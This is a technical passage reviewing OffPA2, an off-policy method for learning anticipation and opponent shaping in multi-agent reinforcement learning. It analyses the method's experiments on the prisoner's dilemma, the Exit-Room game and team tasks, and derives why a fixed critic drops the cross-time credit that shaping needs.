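1. The leader predicts the follower's change, $\Delta a_1 = \hat\eta\,\nabla_{a_1}Q(s, a_1, a_2)$, and updates its policy along the gradient of $Q(s, a_1 + \Delta a_1, a_2)$ with respect to $a_2$, including the shaping term.
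2. It announces the action it plans to move to, $\bar a_2 = a_2 + \hat\eta\,\nabla_{a_2}Q(s, a_1 + \Delta a_1, a_2)$.
3. The follower updates its policy along $\nabla_{a_1}Q(s, a_1, \bar a_2)$, with the stop-gradient operator around $\bar a_2$.

The original HLA assigned the roles at random. HLA-OffPA2 ranks the agents at every update by their shaping capacity,

$$SC_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\big\|(\nabla_{a_i}\Delta a_j)^{\top}\,\nabla_{a_j}Q\big\|,$$

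with $\Delta a_j = \nabla_{a_j}Q$. This is the total size of agent $i$'s shaping terms, and the agent with the largest total leads. For two agents with one-dimensional actions, the mixed derivative of $Q$ appears in both totals and cancels from the comparison. The leader is then the agent whose partner's action has the steeper effect on the team's value, so the agent with more to gain by moving becomes the follower.

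Larger teams have one level for each agent, and the agent at the top updates first. In a team of three, agent 3 is at the top. It predicts agent 1's change, then agent 2's change given agent 1's, and then chooses its own. Agent 2 repeats the process with agent 3's planned action fixed, and agent 1 then responds to both plans. This makes the agents' predictions consistent with the order of moves, but the updates have to be computed one after another. A team of $m$ agents must compute $m(m+1)/2$ action changes per update, or six for a team of three.

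## What the experiments on action anticipation found

Bighashdel and colleagues tested each version of OffPA2 on the kind of game that had motivated the parameter-based method it adapts. They tested LA-OffPA2 on a game in which naive learners circle around the solution, LOLA-OffPA2 on two social dilemmas, and HLA-OffPA2 on team games. They repeated each main experiment five times.

### Baselines and measures

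To test whether predicting actions works better than predicting parameters, Bighashdel and colleagues compared LA-OffPA2 and LOLA-OffPA2 with DiCE-based versions of LA and LOLA. The DiCE agents could access each other's parameters directly, so they did not have to infer them from behaviour.

To test whether anticipation helps at all, the experiments compared against three versions of MADDPG, none of which predicts what other agents will learn. The first was the standard algorithm. The second, CPG-MADDPG, adds the update from *FACMAC*, which recomputes every agent's action and optimises them jointly. The third, PR2-MADDPG, adds "probabilistic recursive reasoning", in which an agent reasons about the other agents' beliefs but not about their next learning step. All the methods used the same network architectures.

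The main measure of performance is the average episode reward. For efficiency, Bighashdel and colleagues define the learning anticipation time complexity of a method as

$$\text{LATC} = \frac{\text{training time per iteration}}{\text{training time per iteration of its naive version}} - 1,$$

where the naive version is the same algorithm without anticipation. An LATC of 0.13 means that anticipation makes each iteration take 13% longer.

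This measure compares a method only with its own naive version, so it does not show which of two methods is faster. In each iteration, OffPA2 trains critics on stored transitions, while DiCE plays new games. Suppose an iteration took 10 milliseconds for naive OffPA2 and 5 for naive DiCE. With LATCs of 0.13 for OffPA2 and 1.06 for DiCE, the full methods would take 11.3 and 10.3 milliseconds, so DiCE would still be faster. Bighashdel and colleagues do not report the raw times.

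### The rotational game

LA-OffPA2's test game has one state and the following payoffs, with agent 1's reward first.

| | Agent 2 takes option 1 | Agent 2 takes option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes option 1** | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Agent 1 takes option 2** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

Each agent's action $a_i$ is its probability of taking option 1. Agent 1's payoff has slope $1 - 2a_2$ in its own action and agent 2's has slope $2a_1 - 1$, so the only equilibrium is at $a_1 = a_2 = 0.5$.

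A short calculation shows why naive learners miss it. Let $x = a_1 - 0.5$ and $y = a_2 - 0.5$ be the agents' distances from equilibrium. The naive gradients are then $-2y$ for agent 1 and $2x$ for agent 2. Together they point at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the agents' current position, so the agents circle, and every step of finite size takes them slightly further out. An LA agent responds to the other's predicted action instead, which changes the gradients to

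$$-2y - 4\hat\eta x \quad\text{and}\quad 2x - 4\hat\eta y.$$

The new terms pull both agents towards the equilibrium, and the pull grows with the prediction length.

The agents did not know the payoffs, so they learned critics from the rewards they received. After 900 episodes with $\hat\eta = 0.8$, LA-OffPA2 ended at an average distance of 0.03 from the equilibrium, with a standard deviation of 0.02. LA-DiCE ended at 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The furthest possible distance is about 0.71, so both LA methods solved the game, while none of the MADDPG versions converged. With five runs each, the difference between the two LA methods is less than two standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

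Anticipation added 0.13 to LA-OffPA2's training time and 1.06 to LA-DiCE's. The increase for LA-DiCE is roughly as expected, because looking one step ahead takes two batches of games instead of one.

This game is an easy case for action anticipation. An agent's policy amounts to one number, and its action does not affect what happens later, so predicting an action is nearly the same as predicting a policy. The experiment is good evidence that the look-ahead term works with a learned critic, but it does not test the shaping term, which LA leaves out.

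### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, played in episodes of 150 rounds, LOLA-OffPA2 ended with an average episode reward of −2.08 (standard deviation 0.02 across runs). LOLA-DiCE ended at −2.16 (standard deviation 0.12). With five runs each, this difference too could be due to chance. Anticipation added 0.16 to the training time of LOLA-OffPA2 and 1.18 to that of LOLA-DiCE. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, LOLA-OffPA2 solved the game and the MADDPG versions did not.

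On the usual scale, however, −2.08 would be a very bad result, because mutual cooperation normally gives each agent −1 a round and mutual defection gives −2. The payoffs and the way Bighashdel and colleagues averaged the rewards are both unclear, so we can't tell whether −2.08 means the agents cooperated.

Their payoff table gives each agent −3 for mutual defection, as did the table in their preprint a year earlier. This conflicts with their statement that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. With −3, an agent facing a defector gets the same payoff whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no reason to stop cooperating. One agent cooperating while the other defects is therefore also an equilibrium. Their statement is correct with the usual −2, so the −3 may be a misprint, but they may also have run the experiment with it.

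They also do not state whether the average episode reward is the average of the two agents' rewards or their sum. The table below gives the value of one round in each case.

| Outcome of the round | Average, defection pays −2 | Average, defection pays −3 | Sum, defection pays −2 | Sum, defection pays −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| One defects | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | −3 |
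| Both defect | −2 | −3 | −4 | −6 |

If the score of −2.08 is the sum over both agents, it averages −1.04 per agent, and both must have cooperated in at least 92% of rounds, whether the payoff for mutual defection was the usual −2 or the printed −3. If the score is an average over the agents, the usual payoff is ruled out, because even permanent mutual defection would give −2. With the printed payoff, both agents must have defected in between 39% and 54% of rounds, which would not count as solving the game.

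The reported scores are more likely sums over the agents than per-agent values. Sums are consistent with the claim that LOLA-OffPA2 solved the game, and they put LOLA-DiCE at −1.08 per agent, close to the −1.06 that Foerster and colleagues reported for LOLA with exact gradients. If the scores were per-agent values, LOLA-DiCE would also have failed at a game in which earlier experiments had found it to cooperate. The paper's code would settle the question, but tue-mps had still not released it in October 2024.

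Even near-complete cooperation would not confirm Bighashdel and colleagues' suggestion that the agents learned tit-for-tat. Two agents that always cooperate get the same score as two that play tit-for-tat, even though any defector could exploit an agent that always cooperates. Foerster and colleagues had measured how often their agents' behaviour matched tit-for-tat, but there is no such measurement for LOLA-OffPA2. Either kind of cooperation is also hard to explain when the critic ignores how a change of policy affects later play.

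The experiments also leave unclear how much experience each method needed. Bighashdel and colleagues trained for 50 episodes, but a single LOLA-DiCE update uses 128 games with batches of 64, the size used in the original DiCE experiments. Either they used much smaller batches or "episode" means something different for DiCE. The main advantage of off-policy learning is that it can reuse old games, but none of their measures compares how many games the two approaches played.

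### The Exit-Room game

Bighashdel and colleagues designed the Exit-Room game, a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, to test LOLA-OffPA2 with many more states. Two agents should cooperate by moving towards exits on the right, but exits on the left tempt them. Each agent sees the last four frames of the game as 90-by-90-pixel colour images. On the first level, agents can move left, move right or do nothing. The second level adds vertical movement, and the third also puts the doors in random places.

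The basic reward is

$$r = \lambda_C\,(c_{\text{self}} + c_{\text{opponent}}) + \lambda_D\,(1 - c_{\text{self}}),$$

where $c$ measures how far an agent has gone towards cooperating, based on its distance from the right door. Raising one's own $c$ by one unit changes one's own reward by $\lambda_C - \lambda_D$ and the other agent's by $\lambda_C$. The game is therefore a social dilemma only if $\lambda_D$ lies between $\lambda_C$ and $2\lambda_C$. Bighashdel and colleagues do not give the two constants. On the second and third levels, the agents also earn a reward for approaching the doors.

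Scores here are normalised average episode rewards, with 0 for the lowest episode reward on a level and 1 for the highest. The agents trained for 450 episodes on the first level and 4,500 on each of the others. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Level | Number of states | LOLA-OffPA2 | LOLA-DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| 2 | 50,625 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.68 ± 0.06 |
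| 3 | 11,390,625 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.12 |

These differences are much too large to be chance, and this is the strongest result in favour of OffPA2 over DiCE. LOLA-OffPA2 also clearly outperformed the MADDPG versions on all three levels, although its performance on the third depended on choosing $\hat\eta$ well.

Bighashdel and colleagues think LOLA-DiCE declines because its gradient estimates become too poor for anticipation when there are many states. This is plausible because products of scores are noisy. But LOLA-DiCE also learns from fresh games, while LOLA-OffPA2 learns from a replay buffer, and a naive learner trained on fresh games might also have struggled with images. Bighashdel and colleagues do not report the reward of naive DiCE, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from anticipation.

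They also measured the cost of higher-order anticipation. The table gives the LATC for each order.

| Order of anticipation | LOLA-OffPA2 | LOLA-DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.24 | 1.39 |
| Second | 0.47 | 2.74 |
| Third | 0.69 | 4.12 |
| Fourth | 0.94 | 5.41 |

The time per iteration grows roughly linearly with the order for both methods. Each further order adds the time of about a quarter of a naive iteration for OffPA2 and about one and a third naive iterations for DiCE, which needs more games for each added order. A fourth-order OffPA2 agent takes nearly twice as long per iteration as a naive one, while a fourth-order DiCE agent takes more than six times as long. The experiment includes no reward results for the higher orders, so it does not show whether the additional reasoning is useful.

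### Coordination in teams

Bighashdel and colleagues first tested HLA-OffPA2 in a particle-coordination game, where two agents move around a plane with two green landmarks and a grey one. Each agent's choice is the landmark nearest to it. Both agents receive 2 if they choose the same green landmark and 0.4 if they both choose the grey one. They lose 20 if they choose different green landmarks, and receive nothing if one chooses green and the other grey.

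Neither agent can see the other, so they have to settle on a convention during training, such as always taking the green landmark on the left. This is difficult because, if the partner picks a landmark at random, going to a green one gives an average reward of −6, while going to the grey one gives about 0.13. An agent that treats its partner's current behaviour as fixed therefore learns to avoid the green landmarks before the two can agree on one.

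The agents trained for 100,000 episodes. MADDPG agents occasionally found the best outcome, but they often went to the grey landmark because of the penalty. Only HLA-OffPA2 consistently reached the reward of 2. This matches the earlier finding that the original HLA overcomes penalties for mismatches when it has exact derivatives.

The remaining tests used six standard tasks. Three come from the particle environment that Lowe and colleagues introduced with MADDPG:

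- In cooperative navigation, three agents work as a team.
- In physical deception, two cooperating agents face an adversary.
- In predator-prey, two predators chase one prey.

The other three tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each, two agents share control of a simulated half-cheetah, walker or reaching arm. In the two tasks with an opposing agent, that agent always used MADDPG.

Bighashdel and colleagues normalise the reward differently here. A score of 0 matches DDPG agents that learn independently, and a score of 1 matches a version of MADDPG with central control during play as well as training. A method that scores 0.42 has closed 42% of the gap between the two. For each run, they kept the model that did best on 100 validation scenarios and tested it on 300 others.

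| Task | MADDPG | CPG-MADDPG | PR2-MADDPG | HLA-OffPA2, fixed random order | HLA-OffPA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Physical deception | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Predator-prey | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Walker | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Reacher | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

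HLA-OffPA2 did best on every task. Its lead over the best MADDPG version ranges from 0.06 on half-cheetah to 0.37 on reacher, where the other methods barely improved on independent learning. Like OffPA2, CPG-MADDPG recomputes all the agents' actions. It scored about the same as standard MADDPG on most tasks, so recomputing the actions probably does not explain HLA-OffPA2's lead.

The column for a fixed random order is an ablation, a test with one component removed. Bighashdel and colleagues assigned the leader and follower roles at random once and kept them, instead of ranking the agents by shaping capacity at every update. This lowered the scores by 0.02 to 0.06, but they stayed above those of every MADDPG version. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having leaders and followers at all, and about a tenth to a third comes from choosing them well.

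Differences this small are hard to judge because the table of results has no standard deviations. However, results were better with the ranking on all six tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times if the ranking made no difference and the tasks were independent.

### How strong the evidence is

All these results come from one research group, which also designed several of the games. Five runs are enough to establish the large differences in the Exit-Room game but not the small ones in the two matrix games.

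The results also depend on tuning the prediction length. For the six team tasks, Bighashdel and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 0.1 for the best value on each task and chose values from 0.003 to 0.04. They used 0.8 and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and the Exit-Room game. They acknowledge that some values made their methods perform worse than methods without anticipation. Someone applying OffPA2 to a new game should expect to do a similar search, and the reported training times do not include the time it takes.

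DiCE was the only earlier shaping method in the comparison. Bighashdel and colleagues cite M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), which existed by 2022, but did not test against it. M-FOS uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn how to influence an opponent over many episodes, and it needs no higher-order derivatives. The MADDPG versions are a reasonable control for the effect of anticipation, since OffPA2 is built on MADDPG, but beating them gives little evidence about how OffPA2 compares with other shaping methods.

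No experiment isolates the shaping term. LA-OffPA2 lacks only that term, so it would have been the obvious control in the two social dilemmas, but Bighashdel and colleagues tested it only in the rotational game. They also did not run LA-OffPA2 or LOLA-OffPA2 on the team tasks, so HLA-OffPA2's advantage there could come partly from anticipation in general rather than from its hierarchy.

In the dilemmas, LOLA-OffPA2 agents also played only with each other, never against a naive learner, the kind of opponent they assume. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* with DUOS, a method that learns its own update rule. Against DUOS in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When they repeated the experiment with DUOS fixed at its final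 policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time. Running both experiments with LOLA-OffPA2 would show whether it shapes its opponents' learning.

### Later work

No later paper appears to have reproduced the OffPA2 experiments, used any of its three methods or included one as a baseline. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues ran a tournament of LOLA, M-FOS and several other shaping methods in up to five games. OffPA2 would have been a natural entry, but they neither included nor cited it. Before the tournament, they checked each method against its published results where they could. Two methods that shape through estimates of the opponent's values failed this check and were left out.

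OffPA2's first author has since moved on to a different approach. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) cites OffPA2 once, in the introduction, but does not test it. Two of its test games, Simple Tag and Simple Adversary, are predator-prey and physical deception under other names. HLA-OffPA2 had beaten MADDPG on both, yet the new paper's baselines are plain DDPG and MADDPG.

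The new method still contains a form of anticipation. It builds a population of policies by repeatedly adding an approximate best response to the current mixture, and it trains the responses for all agents on one shared set of games. In the most successful version, each agent plays the new response it is still learning part of the time, so the data already contain some of the behaviour that the others will face after the next update. In Leduc poker, a small two-player card game, this version was nearly as accurate as training each response separately and used half as many episodes. The choice of training data prepares the agents for each other's next policies, without differentiating a critic to predict a learning step. Because the agents do not try to influence those policies, the method resembles LA more than LOLA.

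## What is lost when the critic is held fixed

Holding the critic fixed leaves out the effect that a policy change has through the agents' later actions. This omission often does little harm, and sometimes none, in an ordinary policy gradient. It is much more serious in the shaping term, because an agent in a repeated game influences its opponent mainly through what it will do in later rounds.

### Where the assumption comes from

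Bighashdel and colleagues refer to an older paper to justify the assumption. In that paper, Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, introduced the first method that trains a policy and a critic together on data from a different policy, called the behaviour policy. They looked for parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \sum_s d^b(s)\, V(s),$$

where $d^b(s)$ is the fraction of time that the behaviour policy spends in state $s$. Since $V(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a)$, the product rule gives

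$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^b(s) \sum_a \Big[\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)}_{\text{kept}} + \underbrace{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)}_{\text{dropped}}\Big].$$

The dropped term describes how an action's value changes when the agent's later behaviour changes. Degris and colleagues left it out because it is hard to estimate from a stream of off-policy data, and they defended the omission with two theorems. According to the first, a small enough step along the remaining term never lowers $J$. According to the second, the remaining term vanishes wherever the true gradient does, so the approximation keeps all the true local optima.

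The defence works best for a tabular policy, which has separate parameters for each state. Changing one affects the agent's behaviour in that state only, so a change that raises the return from that state cannot make the agent act worse anywhere else. Degris and colleagues expected something similar to hold when each parameter affects only a few states, or when the discount factor is small and later rewards hardly matter.

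A later correction, prompted by Hamid Reza Maei, limits both theorems to tabular policies. If states share parameters, an update that helps on average over the states the behaviour policy visits may do harm in the states the new policy visits. The improvement theorem still holds if the data come from the current policy.

The corrected theorems do not cover OffPA2, because its policies are neural networks, in which a single weight affects the actions in many states, and its data come from older and noisier policies.

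### How later states make up the difference

With data from the current policy, a fixed critic gives the exact first-order gradient, even though it leaves out a term in every state. Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, set out the reason in a form that also shows what goes wrong off-policy. Let

$$g(s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a)$$

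be the contribution of state $s$ with the critic held fixed. The true gradient of the state's value is

$$\nabla_\theta V(s) = g(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta V(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy leads from $s$ to $s'$. The last term is what the fixed critic omits in $s$. But $\nabla_\theta V(s')$ has the same form, with its own $g(s')$ and a remainder from the state after that. Continuing in this way from the start state $s^0$ gives

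$$\nabla_\theta V(s^0) = \sum_s d(s)\, g(s), \qquad d(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s^t = s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to $s$.

Suppose an agent passes through state A and then state B. With the critic held fixed, the term for A omits the improvement from the agent also learning to act better in B, but $g(B)$ supplies exactly that improvement. The sum over states is correct as long as each state is weighted by how often the current policy would reach it.

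Off-policy data break this condition. Imani and colleagues showed the consequence in a game with one agent and three states. From the start state S0, action A0 leads to S1 and action A1 leads to S2. The policy receives the same input in S1 and S2, so it has to act the same way in both, although A0 is better in S1 and A1 is better in S2. A0 is the better choice overall. The behaviour policy takes A1 three quarters of the time, so S1 makes up 12.5% of the data and S2 37.5%.

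Imani and colleagues gave the agent exact values and started it close to the best policy, with a 90% chance of A0 in every state. The fixed-critic update still moved it away from that policy. Because S2 appears more often in the data, the update raised the probability of A1 in the two states that look alike. This made S1 less valuable, so A1 became the better choice in S0 too, and the agent ended up taking A1 everywhere.

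Their remedy is to weight each state by an emphatic weighting $m(s)$, which satisfies

$$m(s') = d^b(s') + \gamma \sum_s P(s' \mid s)\, m(s).$$

Each state's weight then accounts for both its share of the data and how often the current policy would reach it from other states. With these weights, the sum of the $g(s)$ is again the exact gradient of $J$ for any smooth policy. In the three-state game, the corrected update reached the best policy.

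The deterministic policy gradient, on which OffPA2 builds, has the same problem. In a version of the game with continuous actions, the agent can earn almost 2 by choosing very negative actions and at most 1 with very positive ones. The agent learned positive actions with the standard deterministic update and negative ones when exact emphatic weights were added. In practice an agent would have to estimate the weights. Imani and colleagues estimated them only for stochastic policies, and in the continuous game the estimated weights did not improve on the standard deterministic update.

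OffPA2 could in principle use a correction of this kind for its ordinary gradient, because its replay buffer also supplies states in the wrong proportions. The shaping term has a different problem, which would remain even if the proportions were right and the critics were exact.

### Credit for a later reply

To shape agent 2, agent 1 needs to know how its own policy changes agent 2's gradient. This is the mixed derivative $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, which *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) identifies as the characteristic ingredient of LOLA. Agent 2's gradient is a sum over states, as above, and agent 1's parameters affect it in three ways:

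- They determine agent 1's action in the same state.
- They determine agent 1's later actions, and so the value of each of agent 2's choices.
- They affect how often the agents reach each state.

OffPA2's shaping term contains only the effect of agent 1's action in the same state.

The score-function formula of Foerster and colleagues shows what is missing. Multiplying out its two sums of scores, one for each agent, gives one product for every pair of times. Write $\psi_i^t = \nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i^t \mid s^t)$ for agent $i$'s score at time $t$ and $Q_2^t$ for agent 2's expected return from that time on. Grouping the pairs then gives

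$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2 = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t Q_2^t \Big[\underbrace{\psi_1^t (\psi_2^t)^{\top}}_{\text{same time}} + \underbrace{\psi_1^t \sum_{k<t}(\psi_2^k)^{\top}}_{\text{agent 1 acts later}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k<t}\psi_1^k\, (\psi_2^t)^{\top}}_{\text{agent 2 acts later}}\Big].$$

The same-time part is the mixed derivative of $Q_2$ with respect to actions, converted to parameters and averaged over states. OffPA2 uses only the deterministic counterpart of this part. A game of 150 rounds has 22,500 pairs of times, of which 150 are same-time pairs.

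Tit-for-tat depends on pairs of actions in which agent 1 acts after agent 2. Suppose agent 2 defects in round 3 and agent 1 retaliates in round 4. The retaliation makes the earlier defection less profitable, and LOLA includes this effect because it pairs agent 2's action in round 3 with agent 1's action in round 4. In OffPA2, each state contributes only the effect of agent 1's action on agent 2's incentive in the same round, so the effect of the round 4 retaliation on the incentive to defect in round 3 is missing.

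In the hand-worked game, agent 1 reciprocates with probability $k$ and agent 2 cooperates with probability $q$. Agent 2's average payoff is $V_2 = -2 - q + 2kq$, so its mixed derivative with respect to $k$ and $q$ is 2. This derivative comes entirely from agent 1's replies in the following round. If an exact critic is held fixed, the mixed derivative is zero in every state, because agent 1's current action does not change what agent 2 gains or loses by cooperating now. The full LOLA agent learns to reciprocate if the prediction length is large enough, but an agent with a fixed critic never does.

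Emphatic weights cannot restore the missing credit because they only change how much each state counts. If the same-time term is zero in every state, any weighted sum of those terms is also zero. For the ordinary gradient, visits to later states supply what the fixed critic leaves out, but the shaping term requires products that link two different times, which no single state supplies.

#### The same omission with a single agent

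Second derivatives raise the same difficulty when there is only one agent. Some parts of the policy Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the agent's return, need only the value function and the scores. *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that these are about as easy to estimate as an ordinary policy gradient. Another part, as *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) explains, multiplies the score by the derivative of $Q$ with respect to the policy's parameters, so it disappears when $Q$ is held fixed. Deterministic policies have the same problem. In *Quasi-Newton Iteration in Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2022), the Hessian contains a product of two effects of the parameters, one on the chance of reaching the next state and one on that state's value.

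*Loaded DiCE* makes the omission adjustable through a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which controls how much earlier actions count in its estimator's second and higher derivatives. At $\lambda = 1$ they count in full, while at $\lambda = 0$ only products of terms from the same time step remain. Setting $\lambda = 0$ reduces noise but introduces a bias that better value estimates do not remove. OffPA2's shaping term corresponds to $\lambda = 0$.

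In shaping, the cross-time terms can matter even near a local optimum, where they become small for a single agent. *Loaded DiCE* describes an earlier single-agent method that deliberately dropped them for that reason. With two agents, a small change in agent 2's parameters hardly affects its return at its own optimum, but that return can still depend strongly on agent 1's parameters, which agent 2 does not control. When both agents always defect, for example, neither can do better alone, yet agent 2 would gain 2 in any round in which agent 1 cooperated. A promise by agent 1 to cooperate after agent 2 does would therefore still change agent 2's incentive.

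*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) keeps credit across time by multiplying one agent's current advantage by a sum over the other agent's past advantages. Computing that sum requires whole sequences of play, whereas OffPA2 samples isolated transitions.

### The prisoner's dilemma with exact critics

The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough that we can calculate what OffPA2 would do with perfect critics. The calculations below, made for this reference, use the standard payoffs and memory-one policies with separate parameters for each state. An agent's action is its probability of cooperating, and the critic averages over the four possible outcomes of the round. In pairs such as CD, the first letter is agent 1's choice and the second is agent 2's.

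Suppose that both agents begin by cooperating with probability one half, whatever happened before. All next states then have the same value, so the critic equals the immediate reward plus a constant. The mixed derivative of agent 2's critic is

$$r_2(CC) - r_2(CD) - r_2(DC) + r_2(DD) = -1 - 0 + 3 - 2 = 0.$$

Cooperating lowers agent 2's immediate reward by exactly 1, whether or not agent 1 cooperates in the same round. Agent 1's action therefore has no effect on agent 2's immediate incentive, and the shaping term is zero. By symmetry, the mixed derivative of agent 1's critic is also zero, which removes the look-ahead term. Only the naive gradient remains. It is −1 in every state, so LOLA-OffPA2 moves towards defection for any prediction length.

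Full LOLA behaves quite differently at the same starting point. Agent 2's incentive to cooperate is its return from cooperating minus its return from defecting. Suppose agent 1 becomes slightly more likely to cooperate after CC. Agent 2 can reach that state only by cooperating, and each unit increase in agent 1's probability of cooperating there adds 2 to agent 2's expected reward in the next round. Agent 1 cooperates in the current round only half the time, so agent 2's incentive rises by $\gamma \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = \gamma$ per unit. If agent 1 instead becomes more likely to cooperate after CD, it rewards defection, and the incentive changes by $-\gamma$. Likewise, the change is $+\gamma$ for DC and $-\gamma$ for DD.

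These changes affect agent 2's incentive in every state, so their effects add up over the game. At $\gamma = 0.96$, the discounted number of visits is 1 for the start state and 6 for each of the other four. The table shows the resulting gradients for agent 1's probability of cooperating in each state, where $\eta$ is the size of the step agent 2 is assumed to take in its own probabilities.

| Previous round | Ordinary gradient | Shaping term in LOLA | Shaping term in LOLA-OffPA2 |
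|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| CC | −6 | +278$\eta$ | 0 |
| CD | −6 | −278$\eta$ | 0 |
| DC | −6 | +278$\eta$ | 0 |
| DD | −6 | −278$\eta$ | 0 |

Under the published LOLA rule, a prediction length above about 0.022 makes agent 1 more cooperative after agent 2 has cooperated and less cooperative after agent 2 has defected. This moves agent 1 toward tit-for-tat, which Foerster and colleagues' agents usually learned with exact gradients. LOLA-OffPA2 does not move agent 1 in this direction.

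#### Away from the starting point

One might hope that the missing influence appears once the policies have moved. In this game, however, an exact critic does not depend on the state at all, because the previous round affects neither the current payoffs nor the next state once both actions are known. With standard payoffs, the mixed derivative of $Q_2$ is therefore the same number in every state:

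$$\gamma\,\big[V_2(CC) - V_2(CD) - V_2(DC) + V_2(DD)\big].$$

As long as agent 2's cooperation benefits agent 1, the shaping term has the same sign in every state, so it can only push agent 1 to cooperate more in all states or less in all states. To learn tit-for-tat from a random start, agent 1 has to cooperate more in some states and less in others.

The number in the formula is also zero for a large class of policies. Suppose each remembered action changes an agent's probability of cooperating by a fixed amount, whatever the other remembered action was. Expected future actions are then a sum of separate effects of the two remembered actions. Expected rewards are too, because cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the four values in the formula cancel.

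This class includes always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat and every other policy that responds only to the opponent's last action. If both agents' policies belong to it, LOLA-OffPA2 with exact critics is the same as naive learning. If the agents started with cooperation probabilities of one half and weighted all states equally, they would reach mutual defection, and the shaping term would stay at zero throughout.

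#### With the printed payoffs

The −3 for mutual defection in Bighashdel and colleagues' payoff table makes the shaping term worse than useless at the random start. The mixed derivative of agent 2's critic becomes

$$-1 - 0 + 3 - 3 = -1.$$

With these payoffs, cooperating lowers agent 2's payoff by 1 if agent 1 cooperates and leaves it unchanged if agent 1 defects. Agent 1 can therefore defect to make agent 2 more willing to cooperate in the same round, and the shaping term pushes it to do so.

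Agent 1's ordinary gradient is now −0.5, and each unit of agent 2's cooperation is worth 2.5 to it. The look-ahead term is $+0.5\hat\eta$ and the shaping term is $-2.5\hat\eta$. At $\hat\eta = 0.8$, the value in the published experiment, the total is

$$-0.5 + 0.4 - 2.0 = -2.1.$$

LOLA-OffPA2 would therefore push towards defection about four times as strongly as naive learning does. Full LOLA would still favour reciprocity with these payoffs, because at $\gamma = 0.96$ the credit for later replies is nearly five times as large as the opposing same-time effect.

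### Possible explanations for the reported cooperation

These results are hard to reconcile with the experiment. If the LOLA-OffPA2 agents' score of −2.08 is a sum over both agents, they appear to have cooperated almost all the time. The calculation assumes exact critics, separate parameters for each state and a particular starting point, none of which the real agents had. Any of these differences might explain the cooperation, but no one has tested them.

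**Errors in the learned critics.** A learned critic may have a nonzero mixed derivative where the true one is zero. At the random start, with $\hat\eta = 0.8$ and the usual payoffs, LOLA-OffPA2 would favour cooperation if both critics had a mixed derivative above 1.25. The critics estimate discounted returns, which are about −37.5 at $\gamma = 0.96$, so an error of about 3% of the return would be enough, although 1.25 is large compared with the rewards, which range from −3 to 0. This explanation requires systematic errors, because accidental ones could equally well be negative and the five runs ended with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The errors would also tend to encourage cooperation in all states, which leads more naturally to unconditional cooperation than to tit-for-tat.

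The agents' policies were networks with two hidden layers and shared parameters across states, so an update based on one state also changed the actions in others. This could accidentally make an agent more cooperative in a particular state, but it cannot explain a general rise in cooperation from the random start. With the usual payoffs, the exact gradient at that start is −1 in every state, so a small step along it lowers the average probability of cooperating over the sampled states, regardless of how the network shares its weights.

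**A different starting point.** Randomly initialised networks do not cooperate with probability exactly one half everywhere, and exploration and sampling noise may move them further away. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.75 after a round in which they made the same choice, and 0.25 otherwise. This policy is outside the class for which the shaping term vanishes. At $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\hat\eta = 0.8$, the mixed derivative of each exact critic is 0.96. After a round of matching choices, agent 1's gradient is then

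$$\underbrace{-0.76}_{\text{ordinary}} \underbrace{{}- 0.58}_{\text{look-ahead}} + \underbrace{1.72}_{\text{shaping}} = +0.38.$$

After the two agents choose differently, the gradient remains negative. The update therefore strengthens the existing pattern, which resembles the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. Two agents who follow this strategy return to cooperation after a mistake, so they would score about as well as two who play tit-for-tat.

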